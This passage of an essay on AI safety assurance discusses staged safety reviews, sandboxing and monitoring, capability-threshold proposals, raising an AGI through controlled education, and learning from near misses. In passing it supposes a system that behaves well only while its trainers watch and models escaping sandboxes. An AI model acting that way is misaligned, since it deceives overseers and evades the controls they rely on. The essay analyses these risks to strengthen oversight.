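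OpenAI filled part of that gap in November. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and says it should not rely on sandboxing alone. During training it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once a model has wider access, it relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on controls in the surrounding software. This resembles the delivery vehicle's staged release, except that the controls engineers can most easily inspect become weaker as the model gains wider access.

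According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed that companies renew these arguments, demonstrating adequate safeguards, each time a model is about to pass a set level of ability. They would measure ability mainly by how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that prediction scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without triggering a new argument, unless the other tests caught it. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce it.

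### Bringing up a baby AGI

Bieger and colleagues argued that no guarantee was possible and suggested education instead. Developers would build an AGI that starts out knowing almost nothing and raise it in the laboratory. They would teach it peaceful ways of reaching its goals, the risks of aggression and the value of relationships, perhaps taking it through stages of moral development. They would withhold harmful skills, on the grounds that a system is unlikely to consider using a skill it has never had. They would also watch it closely, use what they learned to make it safer, and let it develop only as far as they were comfortable with.

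This would give teachers evidence of how the actual system behaves after the experiences it has had. They could also widen its surroundings gradually, as parents do for their children, so that each step would be a small staged release.

The laboratory is a controlled environment, so the paper's own argument limits what anyone can conclude from results there. An adaptive system will keep changing in response to new experiences after it leaves. The external reviewers of DeepMind's case made a similar point about updates, that evidence about one version does not automatically apply to the next. The same problem arises every day for a system that learns continuously. A system that can recognise when it is being trained might also behave well only while its trainers are watching.

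Developers could reply that they never offered a guarantee, only the best available hope, and that they could keep supervising the system after deployment. They could also stop it from learning once it is released, so that the evidence from the controlled environment applies for longer. The system would then lose some of the adaptability that made it "general".

The remedy also depends on the system starting out with little knowledge. The paper names learning to read and gaining access to the internet as steps that might let a system acquire vast amounts of knowledge. Today's language models learn from enormous quantities of text before anyone trains them to behave well, so the harmless early stage in which people were supposed to guide them has largely passed. OpenAI's training without live internet access is the sort of confinement the paper describes, but OpenAI applies it to models that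 can already break into other companies' computers.

### When the first failure could be the last

People improve bridges, aircraft and delivery vehicles partly by studying accidents. Critics object that learning from deployment in this way is unacceptable if the first accident could kill millions of people, because nobody may be left to revise the model and the victims did not agree to be part of the experiment.

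Bieger and colleagues answer that even the most dramatic predictions do not have a system go from harmless to a threat to humanity in a single step, so people will have a chance to intervene. This may be true, but people would have to recognise the intermediate step and be willing to stop there. Several dangerous abilities could also appear between one test and the next. And CrowdStrike's update caused harm without being powerful or intelligent, so a system's past harmlessness is limited reassurance once millions of computers depend on it.

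People can learn from a broken assumption before it causes an accident. Krentsel and colleagues note that a monitor may detect a false assumption before the system visibly does anything wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a hundred sandbox escapes leads to disaster. The first escape then has a 99% chance of causing no disaster and serving as a warning. If the developers ignore it, and 50 escapes happen before they fix the cause, the chance of at least one disaster is about 39%. Where accidents are unacceptable, people can still learn from near misses, provided that near misses happen, somebody notices them, and work stops until the cause is fixed.

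Engineers can rule out some disasters without experience of failure. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil nuclear reactor exploding like an atomic bomb. The best reason not to fear this is that the core does not contain the right material in sufficient concentration, a much stronger reason than a calculation that such an explosion is unlikely. Where engineers cannot rule out a disaster in this way, they often choose a *design basis*, the worst event the system must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami. That choice again depends on foresight. The operator of the Fukushima Daiichi plant had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres, but the one that struck on 11 March 2011 was about 14 metres high.

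The objection is strongest when the harm is irreversible, gives no warning and has no physical limit. A model might cause such harm by helping someone make a new and highly contagious virus. Rolling back the model would not stop the virus, and a small trial would be no safer than a large one if a single user could cause the harm. The developer therefore needs evidence that the model is safe before releasing it, or has to keep it in the laboratory. OpenAI says it held back GPT‑6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But a developer that holds back a model can be at a disadvantage if its competitors do not do the same. Altman and Brockman argue for common standards partly for this reason.
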